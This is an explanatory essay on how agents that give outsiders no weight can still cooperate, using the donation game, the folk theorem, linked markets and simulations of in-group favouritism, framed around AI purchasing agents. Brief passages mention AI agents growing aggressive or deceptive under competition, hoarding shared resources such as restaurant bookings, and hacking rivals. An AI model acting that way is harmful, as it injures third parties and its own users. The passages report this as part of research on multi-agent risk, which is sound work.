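# Exclusionary objectives and cooperation among interdependent agents

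## What does it mean for an agent to exclude others it depends on?

People, firms and computer programs often depend on others whose welfare plays no part in their own aims. For example, two manufacturers might each hand their purchasing to an AI agent, a program that plans, acts, looks at the result and tries again. Each agent serves only its owner and doesn't value the profits of the suppliers or the rival, yet both owners depend on the same few suppliers staying in business and having parts left to sell. The agents may pay promptly and leave some stock for others, or they may squeeze the suppliers and buy up whatever the rival was about to order. Game theorists and evolutionary biologists have long studied what makes such parties behave one way or the other, and researchers now run experiments on this question with AI systems as well as people.

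Purchasing agents of roughly this kind already negotiate supplier contracts, according to a trade-press report, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) evaluates such agents by whether they advance the economic interests of their principals, the parties they act for. Systems in which agents deal with other agents are less common. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for the Australian government and found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design, and that agents facing outsiders mostly do narrow jobs under strict guardrails.

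*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that making each AI agent faithful to its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. The report uses "conflict" broadly, for any outcome among parties with partly opposed interests when another outcome would have helped somebody and hurt nobody. Two purchasing agents that bankrupt a supplier both owners needed would qualify, even if neither agent was hostile. The report argues that agents with the same goal should coordinate better as their communication improves, but that greater capability may worsen conflict between agents with different goals. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and the report acknowledges that AI systems could also help settle disputes by monitoring agreements or acting as mediators.

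### Objective, strategy and selection

An agent that serves only its owner has an *exclusionary objective*: a goal that gives no weight to the welfare of some agents whose actions affect the goal's holder. (In symbols this is a *welfare weight*, w, the amount that one unit of another agent's payoff counts in an agent's own objective. It is zero for indifference and negative for hostility.)

An agent's goals do not fully determine its behaviour. An agent with an *in-group-only strategy*, also called parochial cooperation or in-group favouritism, cooperates with members of its own group and never with outsiders. *Universal cooperation* extends to members of every group, usually on condition that they cooperate too. A purchasing agent that cares nothing for a supplier can follow the universal rule for years, paying every invoice on time, because its owner needs next month's delivery. Conversely,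 a lender who wishes foreigners well may lend only to compatriots, because no court would make a foreign borrower repay.

A *selection process*, meaning whatever determines which agents survive and multiply, usually shapes both the objective and the strategy. Natural selection is the obvious case, but people imitating successful neighbours, developers training an AI model and customers switching products have similar effects. Because selection depends on the results of behaviour, it can spread a refusal to deal with outsiders through a population in which nobody dislikes them. It can also favour indifferent agents that trade with everyone. Hammond and colleagues make the related point that competition may produce dispositions in AI agents, such as aggression or deceptiveness, that are largely independent of the goals their owners assign. So someone who sees an agent turn outsiders away does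 not yet know whether the cause is its goal, its expectations about the outsiders or its training, and each calls for a different remedy.

### The donation game

The standard way to put numbers on this is the *donation game*. Each of two players chooses whether to cooperate, which means paying a cost c so that the other receives a larger benefit b, or to defect, which costs nothing and gives nothing. Let b = 3 and c = 1 from here on. One player's payoffs are then:

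| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | b = 3 | 0 |

If both players cooperate, each receives 3 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. Whatever the other player does, a player gets exactly 1 more by defecting, because a defector doesn't give up the 1. Two self-interested players will therefore both defect and get 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

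This makes the donation game a *prisoner's dilemma*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this type a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) gives the general conditions. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S (here 3 > 2 > 0 > −1), where T is the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating with a defector. The usual extra condition, 2R > T + S (here 4 > 2), ensures that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

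The temptation does not shrink as more people cooperate. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) works out the case of N players who all meet one another: a cooperator earns less than a defector by c + b/(N − 1), however many of the others cooperate. With eleven players the gap is 1.3, and in a very large population it is 1. (The extra term arises because a defector can collect from every cooperator, while a cooperator cannot collect from himself.)

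Cooperation depends a good deal on the ratio of b to c. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) explains that when b = c, mutual cooperation yields no higher payoff than mutual defection, and no strategy can make cooperation a best reply, however long its memory. A ratio of three is fairly favorable to cooperation by comparison. According to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), many real opportunities for cooperation have ratios between one and two, so results at b = 3 and c = 1 probably overstate cooperation a little.

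### Repeated play

The only *Nash equilibrium* (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone) in a single round of the donation game is mutual defection. Repeating the game changes this because a player may earn more in the long run by maintaining a good relationship, according to *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022).

The *discount factor*, δ, is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, so it determines how much the long run matters. It lies between 0 and 1 and can represent either impatience or the chance that there will be another round. A payoff of x in every round, starting now, is worth x + δx + δ²x + …, which sums to x/(1 − δ).

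Suppose an agent cares only about its own payoff, and its partner cooperates until the agent first defects, then never cooperates again. The agent receives 2 per round if both cooperate, while defecting gives it 3 once and 0 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ = 0.5, permanent cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, so the agent cooperates. At δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth only 2.5, so the agent defects. An exclusionary objective therefore does not entail an exclusionary strategy, because the agent's choice also depends on its partner's rule and on how much it values future payoffs.

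Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Under the folk theorem, patient enough players can sustain mutual cooperation as an equilibrium, but many other equilibria are possible too. If each player expects the other to defect whatever happens, defecting is the best reply at every value of δ. A model's assumptions about patience also matter. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* uses infinitely many rounds and no discounting, which removes one of the main reasons cooperation can fail.

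### Stable and costly

In the early 1970s, John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary biology's test for whether a strategy used by a whole population can keep out rare newcomers who play differently. A strategy s is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every other strategy t, either E(s, s) > E(t, s), or E(s, s) = E(t, s) and E(s, t) > E(t, t), where E(s, t) is the payoff to s against t. Defection is evolutionarily stable in the one-shot donation game because defectors earn 0 from each other, while a lone cooperator among them earns −1.

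In the repeated game with δ = 0.5, a population that cooperates until the first defection keeps out permanent defectors, who earn 3 while the residents earn 4. But unconditional cooperators earn as much as the residents, so their numbers can grow by chance, and once there are enough of them, defectors can profit by exploiting them. A looser definition of *stable* is therefore more useful. A strategy is stable in this sense if no agent or small group of newcomers can earn more by abandoning it while the rest keep to it, even if they can earn the same.

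A population of permanent defectors that resists scattered conditional cooperators can give way to the same newcomers if they are clustered. A rare conditional cooperator loses 1 in each relationship with a defector and gains 4 in each relationship with its own kind (again at δ = 0.5). The defectors earn roughly nothing, so the conditional cooperator does better than they do if more than a fifth of its relationships are with its own kind.

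None of this says that a stable strategy is good for those who follow it. Let two groups both follow the in-group-only strategy in one-shot meetings:

- Each meeting across the line yields 0 to both sides, where universal cooperation would yield 2. Exclusion is *costly*.
- A member who starts helping outsiders while everyone else keeps refusing earns −1 instead of 0. Exclusion is *stable*.

Whether exclusion leaves a group worse off depends on how the whole arrangement compares with another, while its stability depends on how one member's options compare within the existing arrangement. Showing that exclusion makes a group worse off therefore gives no reason to expect the group to give it up, since no member can gain the 2 by changing course alone. Exclusion can also make a group worse off without being stable. Suppose the same parties meet repeatedly at δ = 0.5, and the outsiders cooperate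 until someone refuses them. A member now gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by refusing, so any member gains by dropping the exclusion. Where the burden of helping outsiders would exceed the value of the help, exclusion may be stable without making the group worse off.

Selection can also favour exclusion when it rewards rank instead of amount. If a developer pits two agents against each other and keeps whichever earns more, mutual cooperation (2 each) and mutual defection (0 each) are both ties, but a defector beats a cooperator by 3 to −1. Defectors therefore win the contest, even though two defectors earn nothing together. Hammond and colleagues raise this possibility for AI systems that developers select on relative performance, where one agent's loss is another's gain, but they leave open whether present training methods have this effect.

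### Coupling and capability

The terms "interdependence" and "power" are too broad to describe what follows from these games. *Coupling* is how much one agent's results depend on other agents. Reid and colleagues use the word for almost any channel through which agents affect each other, even a file system they both read and write, but three kinds of coupling need separate treatment.

One factor is how often the groups meet. If a tenth of a member's encounters are with outsiders, mutual exclusion lowers that member's average payoff per encounter by 0.2; if half are, it lowers it by 1. But groups can meet often without the same individuals meeting again. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) models an infinite population in which no pair meets twice. In each encounter, one player is the donor and the other the recipient,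 and the donor can base its decision only on the recipient's reputation. Personal retaliation, the only enforcement mechanism in the example with δ, is therefore impossible.

Payoffs can also be tied directly. A manufacturer that owns a tenth of its supplier gets back 0.3 of every benefit of 3 that it confers on the supplier. Even an agent with a welfare weight of zero counts this 0.3, because the money belongs to its owner.

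The groups may instead draw on a common resource. Even if the two purchasing agents never exchange a message, either can empty the warehouse before the other orders. Hammond and colleagues give the small-scale example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) adds a resource to the donation game by making the benefit b depend on the resource's condition, rising from b₀ when it is depleted to b₁ when it is full. If b₀ = 2 and b₁ = 4, a half-full resource gives b = 3. The cost stays at 1, so depletion reduces the benefit of cooperation but not the one-round saving from defecting.

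*Capability* similarly divides into productive capability, foresight, and the power to harm others or resist harm from them. Productive capability lets an agent provide more benefit to others or give up less to provide it. Foresight is the ability to trace consequences and plan for them. It differs from patience because an agent that fails to foresee retaliation will behave as if δ were close to zero, even if its owner cares a great deal about next year. Among AI systems, the power to harm could include hacking a rival to restrict its resources.

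The last kind is the ability to replace what a partner supplies. It affects an agent's *outside option*, which is what the agent would earn per round if cooperation with that partner ended. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scripts an extreme case, in which a supplier knows that the purchaser is in a hurry, has no other suppliers and can pay at most $120. The supplier plans to make a token concession and keep nearly all the gain from the trade. A purchaser with ten other suppliers would get a much better offer, even if it were no better at making things or planning ahead.

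These kinds of capability can have opposite effects on whether an agent excludes a partner. More foresight leads the agent to give more weight to what it would lose by driving the partner away, but being able to replace the partner quickly reduces that loss. An AI system might well gain both capabilities in the same upgrade.

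## Can an agent that gives outsiders no weight still cooperate with them?

An agent with an exclusionary objective can cooperate with outsiders if it expects to meet the same ones again and cares enough about what they can do for it later. The earlier example, in which such an agent cooperated at δ = 0.5 but not at δ = 0.2, is a special case of the folk theorem, which got its name because it was widely known among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it.

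### The folk theorem

According to *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986), any individually rational outcome of a game can arise as a Nash equilibrium when the same players repeat the game forever and discount the future little enough. An outcome is *individually rational* if it gives every player more than their *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the donation game, the worst a partner can do is defect in every round. The best reply is to defect too, so the minimax payoff is 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so the theorem covers it.

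In the proof, everyone follows the agreed pattern until one player departs from it, after which the others hold that player to the minimax payoff permanently. If the player is patient enough, the one-time gain from departing is smaller than the loss that follows. The argument works for players who care nothing for each other, because each only has to care about their own future.

A small increase in patience can make cooperation possible. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium whenever the discount factor δ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 there are many more, including one in which both players cooperate until somebody defects. The players also need to observe each other's actions, since they can't respond to a defection they don't know about. And they must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in that round,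 which would leave them no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

A threat only deters if the other player expects it to be carried out. In some games, punishing a defector hurts the punisher so much that the punisher would rather forgive. Fudenberg and Maskin deal with this by having players punish anyone who fails to punish. The donation game is simpler because defecting is the best reply to a defector, so a player loses nothing by carrying out a threat of permanent defection. Fudenberg and Maskin credit James Friedman with the theorem for this simpler kind of threat, in which players return to a single-round equilibrium after any breach.

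### Indifference and hostility

How patient agents must be to sustain cooperation depends on what they want. The calculation below is original, but it uses only Friedman's kind of threat and the payoffs of the donation game. Suppose two agents each maximize their own payoff plus w times the other's, where w is the welfare weight. Both cooperate until either defects, then both defect forever.

1. While both cooperate, each earns b − c per round. An agent values a round of this at (1 + w)(b − c), and values cooperating forever at (1 + w)(b − c)/(1 − δ).
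2. If the agent defects, it earns b in that round and its partner loses c, which the agent values at b − wc. Every later round is worth 0.
3. The agent therefore cooperates if (1 + w)(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b − wc, or equivalently if δ ≥ 1 − (1 + w)(b − c)/(b − wc).
4. Putting the right-hand side over a common denominator gives **δ ≥ (c − wb)/(b − wc)**.

The numerator, c − wb, is what the agent gains at once by defecting: it saves c, and its partner goes without b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the formula gives these results:

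| Welfare weight w | Immediate gain from defecting | Value of each later round of cooperation | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 2.67 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | δ ≥ 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | δ ≥ 0.71 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | no δ below 1 is enough |

An agent with w = 1/3 cares just enough about its partner to break even by helping, even in a single round. Above 1/3, it would help a partner who never helped back. An indifferent agent (w = 0) needs only a little patience to cooperate. At w = −0.5, defecting is more attractive because the agent counts depriving its partner of 3 as a gain of 1.5. Continued cooperation is also less attractive because the agent subtracts half of the partner's earnings from its own.

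At w = −1, an agent cares only about the difference between its own payoff and the other agent's. If both agents have this objective, one's gain is the other's loss, so there is no arrangement they both prefer to mutual defection. The folk theorem doesn't show that they can cooperate, because no outcome gives both agents more than their minimax payoffs. A developer who keeps whichever of two agents earns more is rewarding this objective, even if the developer doesn't think of it as hostile.

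It is tempting to think of hostility as indifference plus a bit more reluctance, which a good enough deal could overcome. This is wrong. As b grows, the patience an indifferent agent needs, c/b, falls towards zero. For a hostile agent it falls only towards −w. With w = −0.5 and c = 1, the threshold is about 0.71 at b = 3, 0.64 at b = 5 and 0.51 at b = 100, and it never drops below 0.5. So at δ = 0.5 no benefit, however large, would make that agent cooperate, since a larger benefit to itself comes with a larger benefit to a partner it wants to see do badly. (Mild hostility is less of a problem. At δ = 0.5 and b = 3, an agent cooperates as long as w is at least −0.2.)

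The two agents can have different weights. Each agent's condition includes its own w but not its partner's, and with unequal partners it would also include that agent's own benefit, cost and discount factor. Cooperation requires both conditions to hold. An indifferent agent would cooperate at δ = 0.5, but if it knows that its partner has a weight of −0.5, it expects the partner to defect and has no reason to cooperate first.

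Patient agents cooperate even when they are indifferent to each other, so their behaviour can look a lot like mutual concern. *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition* (Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga, 2021) models competition between two leading firms and describes prices as if each firm put a weight between 0 and 1 on the other's profits. The firms in the model put no weight on each other's profits, and the number is a convenient measure of how far prices have risen above the competitive level. Someone who saw only the prices might conclude that each firm cared about the other's profits. The mistake would become clear once the firms became impatient, or once one of them could undercut the other without being noticed.

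### Linked dealings

The same parties often deal with each other in several ways at once. Two manufacturers might share a warehouse and also license each other's patents, and either could respond to a breach of one arrangement by ending both. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, analysed this possibility for firms that compete in more than one market, and identified conditions under which contact across markets helps firms to collude. (Collusion is cooperation between the firms at their customers' expense, so two agents can cooperate with each other while giving a third party no weight at all.)

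The mechanism depends on there being some markets where the threat of a price war is stronger than it needs to be. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, explains that firms that link their markets can use this excess to keep prices high in a market where the threat alone would be too weak.

The same thing happens with donation games. Suppose two indifferent agents at δ = 0.5 play one game with b = 1.5 and c = 1 and another with b = 5 and c = 1. In the first game, defecting saves 1 now and loses 0.5 in every later round. Those later losses, once discounted, add up to only 0.5, so cooperation fails. In the second game, defecting also saves 1, but the discounted later losses add up to 4, which leaves a slack of 3.

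Now suppose that a defection in either game ends cooperation in both. An agent that defects in one game does best to defect in the other too. Defecting in both saves it 2 but loses it 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, so it prefers to cooperate in both. In general, linked cooperation between indifferent agents requires δ to be at least the sum of the costs divided by the sum of the benefits, which here is 2/6.5, or about 0.31. Without the link, the first game requires a δ of at least 0.67 and the second at least 0.2.

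Linking two dealings helps only if they differ. Two copies of the b = 1.5 game would double both what an agent loses by a breach and what it saves, so the threshold would stay at 0.67. Thomas reports that Bernheim and Whinston call this an "irrelevance result" for identical markets. At least one of the games must also sustain cooperation on its own, with room to spare. Two hostile agents with w = −0.5 need a δ of about 0.64 even in the better game, so at δ = 0.5 neither game sustains cooperation alone and linking them can't help.

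Linking can also spread a breakdown in cooperation when agents sometimes mistake bad luck for a breach. Thomas gives an example with two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a slump that firms cannot tell apart from a rival's price cut. If the firms treat the markets separately, collusion breaks down in both with a probability of 1/16. If a slump in either market sets off a price war in both, the probability is 7/16. Thomas concedes that these strategies are too simple, but the example does show that a threat covering everything can do more damage when it is set off by accident.

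It's hard to say how much linking matters in real markets. Eizenberg and colleagues report that earlier empirical studies generally found higher prices where firms met in more markets. But when they studied the Israeli markets for packaged hummus and instant coffee, which the same two firms lead, they found that linking the two could raise prices only slightly. Part of their explanation is that linking works best when each firm has more than enough reason to cooperate in the market where the other is tempted to undercut. If the same firm is the more tempted one in both markets, linking them does little to restrain it.

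### Whether agents learn to link

The calculations so far assume that agents already follow the cooperative strategies. Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020) asked whether a population would adopt them in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*. They simulated 50 players who each played two repeated donation games with every other player, one with b = 5 and the other with b = 3, both with c = 1. Everyone began by always defecting. From time to time a player tried a random new strategy or considered copying another player, and was more likely to copy one who earned more. A strategy could respond only to the partner's most recent moves.

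In one version, a player's choice in each game could depend only on what the partner had just done in that game. In the other version, it could depend on what the partner had done in both. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, players cooperated this often:

| | Game with b = 5 | Game with b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Games kept separate** | 74.1% | 37.5% |
| **Linking allowed** | 87.2% | 64.4% |

Cooperation rose more in the less valuable game, as expected from the argument about slack. More surprisingly, it also rose in the more valuable game, whose slack had been helping to sustain cooperation in the other.

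Linking the games helps cooperation because it loosens the limit on how forgiving a strategy can be. If the games are separate, a strategy that always answers cooperation with cooperation is an equilibrium only if it forgives a defection with a probability of at most 1 − c/b, which is 0.8 in the b = 5 game and 0.67 in the b = 3 game. If the games are linked, only a weighted average across the two has to be low enough. For example, a player can always forgive a defection in the b = 3 game within that game, as long as it then cooperates with a probability of at most 0.8 in the b = 5 game. Many more strategies meet this looser requirement, so players who experiment at random find one sooner. The cooperative strategies also last longer. It took about 1,000 random newcomers before one displaced an established cooperative strategy in separate games, and more than 18,000 in linked games.

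This differs from Bernheim and Whinston's mechanism because linking the games made the population more likely to reach a cooperative equilibrium that already existed. Donahue and colleagues assume infinitely many rounds and no discounting, so cooperation was an equilibrium in both games before they were linked. They note that linking can have this effect even when the games are identical, in which case it adds no new equilibrium outcomes.

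They also tested players who remember their own last move as well as their partner's. A well-known strategy for such players, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, repeats a move that paid off and changes one that did not. It sustains cooperation in separate games only if b is at least 2c in each. A linked alternative, which cooperates in every game if the two players' last moves matched in each, requires only that the total benefits be at least twice the total costs. The pair of games with b = 1.5 and b = 5 meets only the second condition, since 1.5 is less than 2c but the total benefit of 6.5 is more than 4, twice the total cost.

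However, Donahue and colleagues found that linking could slightly reduce cooperation in coordination games, where players do best by matching each other and cooperation doesn't depend on threats.

Experiments with people are less encouraging. *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which each participant played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either with one partner or with a different partner in each. According to the *Online Appendix to “Multigame Contact”*, cooperation in theory required a continuation probability (which plays the role of δ) of at least 0.11 in the easy game, 0.52 in the hard game, and 0.38 when the same pair played both. In sessions where the probability was 0.5, cooperation in the hard game should therefore have been possible only between people who shared both games. But having a single partner did not raise overall cooperation.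 The working-paper version, by Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, explains that participants often did link the games, which helped some pairs cooperate in both but made pairs less likely to cooperate in just one.

*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) added a comparison with people who played only one game. In each of at least 20 rounds, 316 students in the UK could give up 2 points to give a partner 4 points in one game or 3 points in the other. In the more valuable game, participants cooperated 78.6% of the time when it was their only game, 60.5% when they played both games with the same partner and 62.4% when they had a different partner in each. The corresponding rates in the less valuable game were 70.3%, 54.0% and 52.2%.

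The participants with a single partner linked their games. Rossetti and colleagues estimate that, in the more valuable game, these participants cooperated 90.5% of the time after their partner had cooperated in both games, and 64.8% after their partner had defected in the other game. For participants with different partners, the rate fell only from 85.8% to 84.2%. Those with a single partner therefore used the threat recommended in the theory, but they still cooperated less.

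This doesn't quite refute the theory, because the gap appeared in the first round, before anyone had a defection to respond to. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that people may approach two simultaneous games differently from a single game. It probably also matters that participants cooperated in 70% of rounds of the less valuable game when they played it alone, so linking the games had less room to raise cooperation than in the simulations. Still, the experiments give little support to the idea that adding more kinds of dealings between two groups will by itself make people cooperate more.

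### Equilibria that leave outsiders with nothing

The folk theorem shows that cooperation with outsiders is possible, but not that it will happen. Eizenberg and colleagues note that repeated games of this kind typically have infinitely many equilibria, and that firms may compete fiercely even when they are patient enough to collude. In the simulations with separate games, cooperation in the b = 3 game was an equilibrium throughout, but players cooperated there only 37.5% of the time.

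Mutual defection, which leaves outsiders with nothing, remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. The theorem also allows arrangements in which one side does nearly all the giving. Suppose an outsider cooperates in every round and an insider in only two rounds out of five, with b = 3 and c = 1. The outsider averages 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 per round, and the insider averages 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. Both do better than the 0 they would get from mutual defection, so if both are patient enough, the threat of ending the relationship keeps the outsider cooperating on these terms. The outsider's average could be even lower, as long as it stays above zero.

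Links between relationships can even sustain exclusion. Suppose a group member has five partners inside the group and one outside, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.5 in every relationship. The outsider will cooperate until somebody defects, so that relationship would be worth 4 to the member. But the other members stop cooperating with anyone they see helping an outsider. If the member obeys this rule, the five inside relationships are worth 5 × 4 = 20. The best way to break it is to defect on all five insiders at once, for a single gain of 15, and keep cooperating with the outsider. That gives a total of 19, so the member does better by obeying.

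The other members have no reason to relent either, because someone who expects to be shunned will defect on them, and their best reply is to defect too. Without the rule, the member could have had all six relationships, worth 24. Every member in the same position loses 4 by following the rule, but none can do better by breaking it alone, even though none of them wishes the outsider harm.

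## Why do in-group-only strategies win in so many simulations?

A group that shuns anyone who helps outsiders can keep an exclusion going, but it might seem that somebody has to lay down the rule first. In many simulations nobody does. Agents begin with random strategies and reproduce according to their payoffs, and after enough generations most of them help their own group and refuse everyone else. In some of these models offspring settle beside their parents, so neighbours are mostly family. In others, groups compete and the winners replace the losers. (Reputation alone can also produce favouritism, with neither family clusters nor war.)

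### Tags on a grid

The best-known example is a simulation by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006). Its world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges join up, so that every cell has four neighbours. Each agent occupies one cell and never moves. It has a *tag*, a visible mark of one of four groups, and two inherited rules: whether to help neighbours with the same tag, and whether to help neighbours with a different one. That makes four possible strategies:

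| Strategy | Helps same tag | Helps other tags | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group-only ("ethnocentric") | yes | no | 75% |
| Universal ("humanitarian") | yes | yes | 15% |
| Selfish | no | no | 8% |
| Traitorous | no | yes | 2% |

The grid starts empty, and each cycle has four steps:

1. A newcomer with a random tag and random rules lands on an empty cell.
2. Every agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing and plays a one-shot donation game with each neighbour. Helping costs the helper 1 percentage point of that chance and gives the neighbour 3, so the ratio of b to c is again three.
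3. Agents take turns, in random order, to try to place a copy of themselves in an empty neighbouring cell. Each trait of the copy has a 0.5% chance of mutating.
4. Each agent dies with a probability of 10%.

The final shares are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles. Halving or doubling the size of the grid, the number of tags or the cost of helping makes little difference to them.

Agents in this simulation have no memory, and no rule makes them favour their own tag. Defection is also the best choice in any single game, but helpers survive because offspring are placed next to their parents. A selfish agent that reproduces soon has selfish copies as neighbours, which give it nothing, while a helper's copies help it in return. A grid restricted to in-group-only agents holds 1,615 of them on average, compared with about 659 agents on a grid restricted to selfish ones.

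### Why universal cooperators lose

Universal cooperators help their own copies too, so the grid alone doesn't explain why they end up at 15%. Hammond and Axelrod attribute this mainly to free-riders. Universal cooperators help selfish agents of every tag, whereas in-group-only agents help only the selfish agents who share their tag.

A simple test is to rerun the model with fewer strategies. With only universal cooperators and selfish agents, the cooperators average 1,517 and the selfish agents 143. With only in-group-only and selfish agents, the averages are 1,414 and 157. Universal cooperators therefore cope well with free-riders. But when they share the grid only with in-group-only agents, they average 257, against 1,369 for the in-group-only agents. In a statistical analysis of 50 runs of the full model, universal cooperators decline as in-group-only agents increase after the grid fills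 up, and the number of selfish agents mediates essentially none of this relationship.

The damage happens at the borders between clusters. Take an agent with two neighbours of its own tag who help it, one neighbour from another group and one empty cell. Its chance of filling the empty cell when its turn comes follows from the model's costs and benefits:

| | The outsider helps | The outsider refuses |
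|---|---|---|
| **Agent helps the outsider** | 18% | 15% |
| **Agent refuses** | 19% | 16% |

When a universal cooperator faces an in-group-only agent, the universal cooperator has a 15% chance of reproducing and the in-group-only agent has a 19% chance, so the in-group-only cluster tends to spread along the border.

What does an agent lose by refusing outsiders here? Nothing, because the outsider cannot respond. The universal cooperators in this model are of an unusually helpless kind, since they go on paying neighbours who have never paid them back. Yet the neighbours do meet again. Two adjacent agents both survive a cycle with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, far above the 0.33 that was enough for two indifferent agents to cooperate in the repeated game. The model simply leaves out any strategy that could use this. (Reciprocity might still have a harder time here than in the earlier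 calculation, because neighbours compete for the same empty cells and each gains something from the other's bad luck.)

Until clusters touch, in-group-only agents and universal cooperators behave identically, and chance decides which is ahead. In 50 runs, universal cooperators had a clear early lead in 16, in-group-only agents in another 16, and neither in 18. Making the first 20 newcomers universal cooperators gives them an early advantage, but doing the same in cycles 101 to 120 has almost no effect. By about cycle 300 the grid is full and clusters meet on all sides, and in-group-only agents take over in every run.

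Exclusion is stable in this world, but it slightly reduces the population. A grid with only in-group-only agents holds about 5% fewer agents than the 1,707 on a grid with only universal cooperators. The loss is small because fewer than a fifth of encounters are with outsiders.

### Strangers or relatives

Critics object that the model is about kinship rather than groups. Around three quarters of encounters on the grid are between relatives, meaning agents descended from the same newcomer. A neighbour with the same tag is a relative 89% of the time, and a relative has the same tag 95% of the time. An agent that helps only its own tag is therefore mostly helping relatives, and it rarely turns one away by mistake. Biologists call this *kin selection*, the spread of a trait because it benefits relatives who also carry it, and explaining it requires no special theory of ethnocentrism.

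Several changes to the model support the objection:

- **Random meetings.** If agents meet anyone in the population, once per cycle, selfish agents reach 61% and in-group-only agents 23%. With four meetings per cycle the figures are 86% and 10%. With only two tags, agents who help only outsiders do about as well as those who help only insiders.
- **More neighbours.** In-group-only agents do best with six neighbours and only tie with selfish agents at sixteen.
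- **Unreliable tags.** If a copy has a 30% chance of a different tag from its parent's, universal cooperators overtake in-group-only agents.
- **A better signal.** If some agents can recognise relatives directly and help only them, they take 76% of the population and leave in-group-only agents 16%.

*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) reports that more cooperation evolves when the groups are removed from Hammond and Axelrod's model altogether. On this result, local interaction supports cooperation by itself and favouritism adds none, so the simulation is not evidence that cooperation requires favouritism.

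Defenders of the model reply that people and animals often live near their kin, and that early humans moved less than people do now. They add that tag models without a grid tend to need very many tags, and tags that mutate at different rates from strategies, before in-group helping evolves. Both points are fair, but they imply that the result depends on who lives next to whom. It would be a mistake to apply the 75% figure to strangers who merely share a nationality or an employer. The border calculation is more robust. Anyone who helps all comers unconditionally will lose ground to neighbours who take the help and give none, if the two are competing for the same space.

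### War

Fighting between groups can also favor exclusion. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulate 20 groups of 26 foragers, each of whom is either altruistic or not and either parochial or tolerant. Each altruist contributes 0.01 to a common pot, and each contribution produces 0.02, which is shared equally among the group. A contributor gets back less than 0.001 from its own contribution, so altruists always do worse than non-altruists in the same group.

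Parochial agents are hostile to other groups and gain nothing when two groups meet peacefully. In such a meeting, each tolerant member gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, or 0.026 if all 26 are tolerant. By refusing outsiders, parochial agents can therefore miss out on more than twice the net 0.01 that each member of a fully altruistic group earns from the common pot.

Victory can outweigh the loss. Choi and Bowles (2007) set out the rules in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. An encounter is hostile with a probability of one minus the product of the shares of tolerant members in the two groups. Only *parochial altruists*, who are hostile to outsiders and willing to take risks for their own side, fight. Suppose they make up 60% of one group and 30% of the other, and relations have turned hostile. War then breaks out with a probability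 of 0.3, the difference between the shares. The stronger group wins with a probability of 0.65, and otherwise the result is a draw. Either way, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, the losers also lose 75% of their survivors, and the winners' offspring replace them.

Every agent starts out tolerant and non-altruistic. Over many thousands of generations, the population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of agents are altruists, about 15% are parochial, and only 4% are both. In the warlike state, about 85% of agents have each trait, two-thirds are parochial altruists, and three-quarters of encounters between groups are hostile. Refusing outsiders then loses an agent little, because only 15% of the other group is tolerant and even a peaceful meeting brings a tolerant agent just 0.004. Switches between the two states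 are rare but quick, and can take fewer than 200 generations.

The warlike state is not stable in the sense used so far. Choi and Bowles calculate that a parochial altruist would usually have more surviving offspring if it became tolerant or stopped helping its group, even allowing for the greater risk of defeat. Selection within each group therefore favors these changes, but war counteracts it because groups with many fighters replace groups with few. Exclusion can thus last even where each excluder would gain by giving it up, so its persistence cannot be predicted from individual incentives alone.

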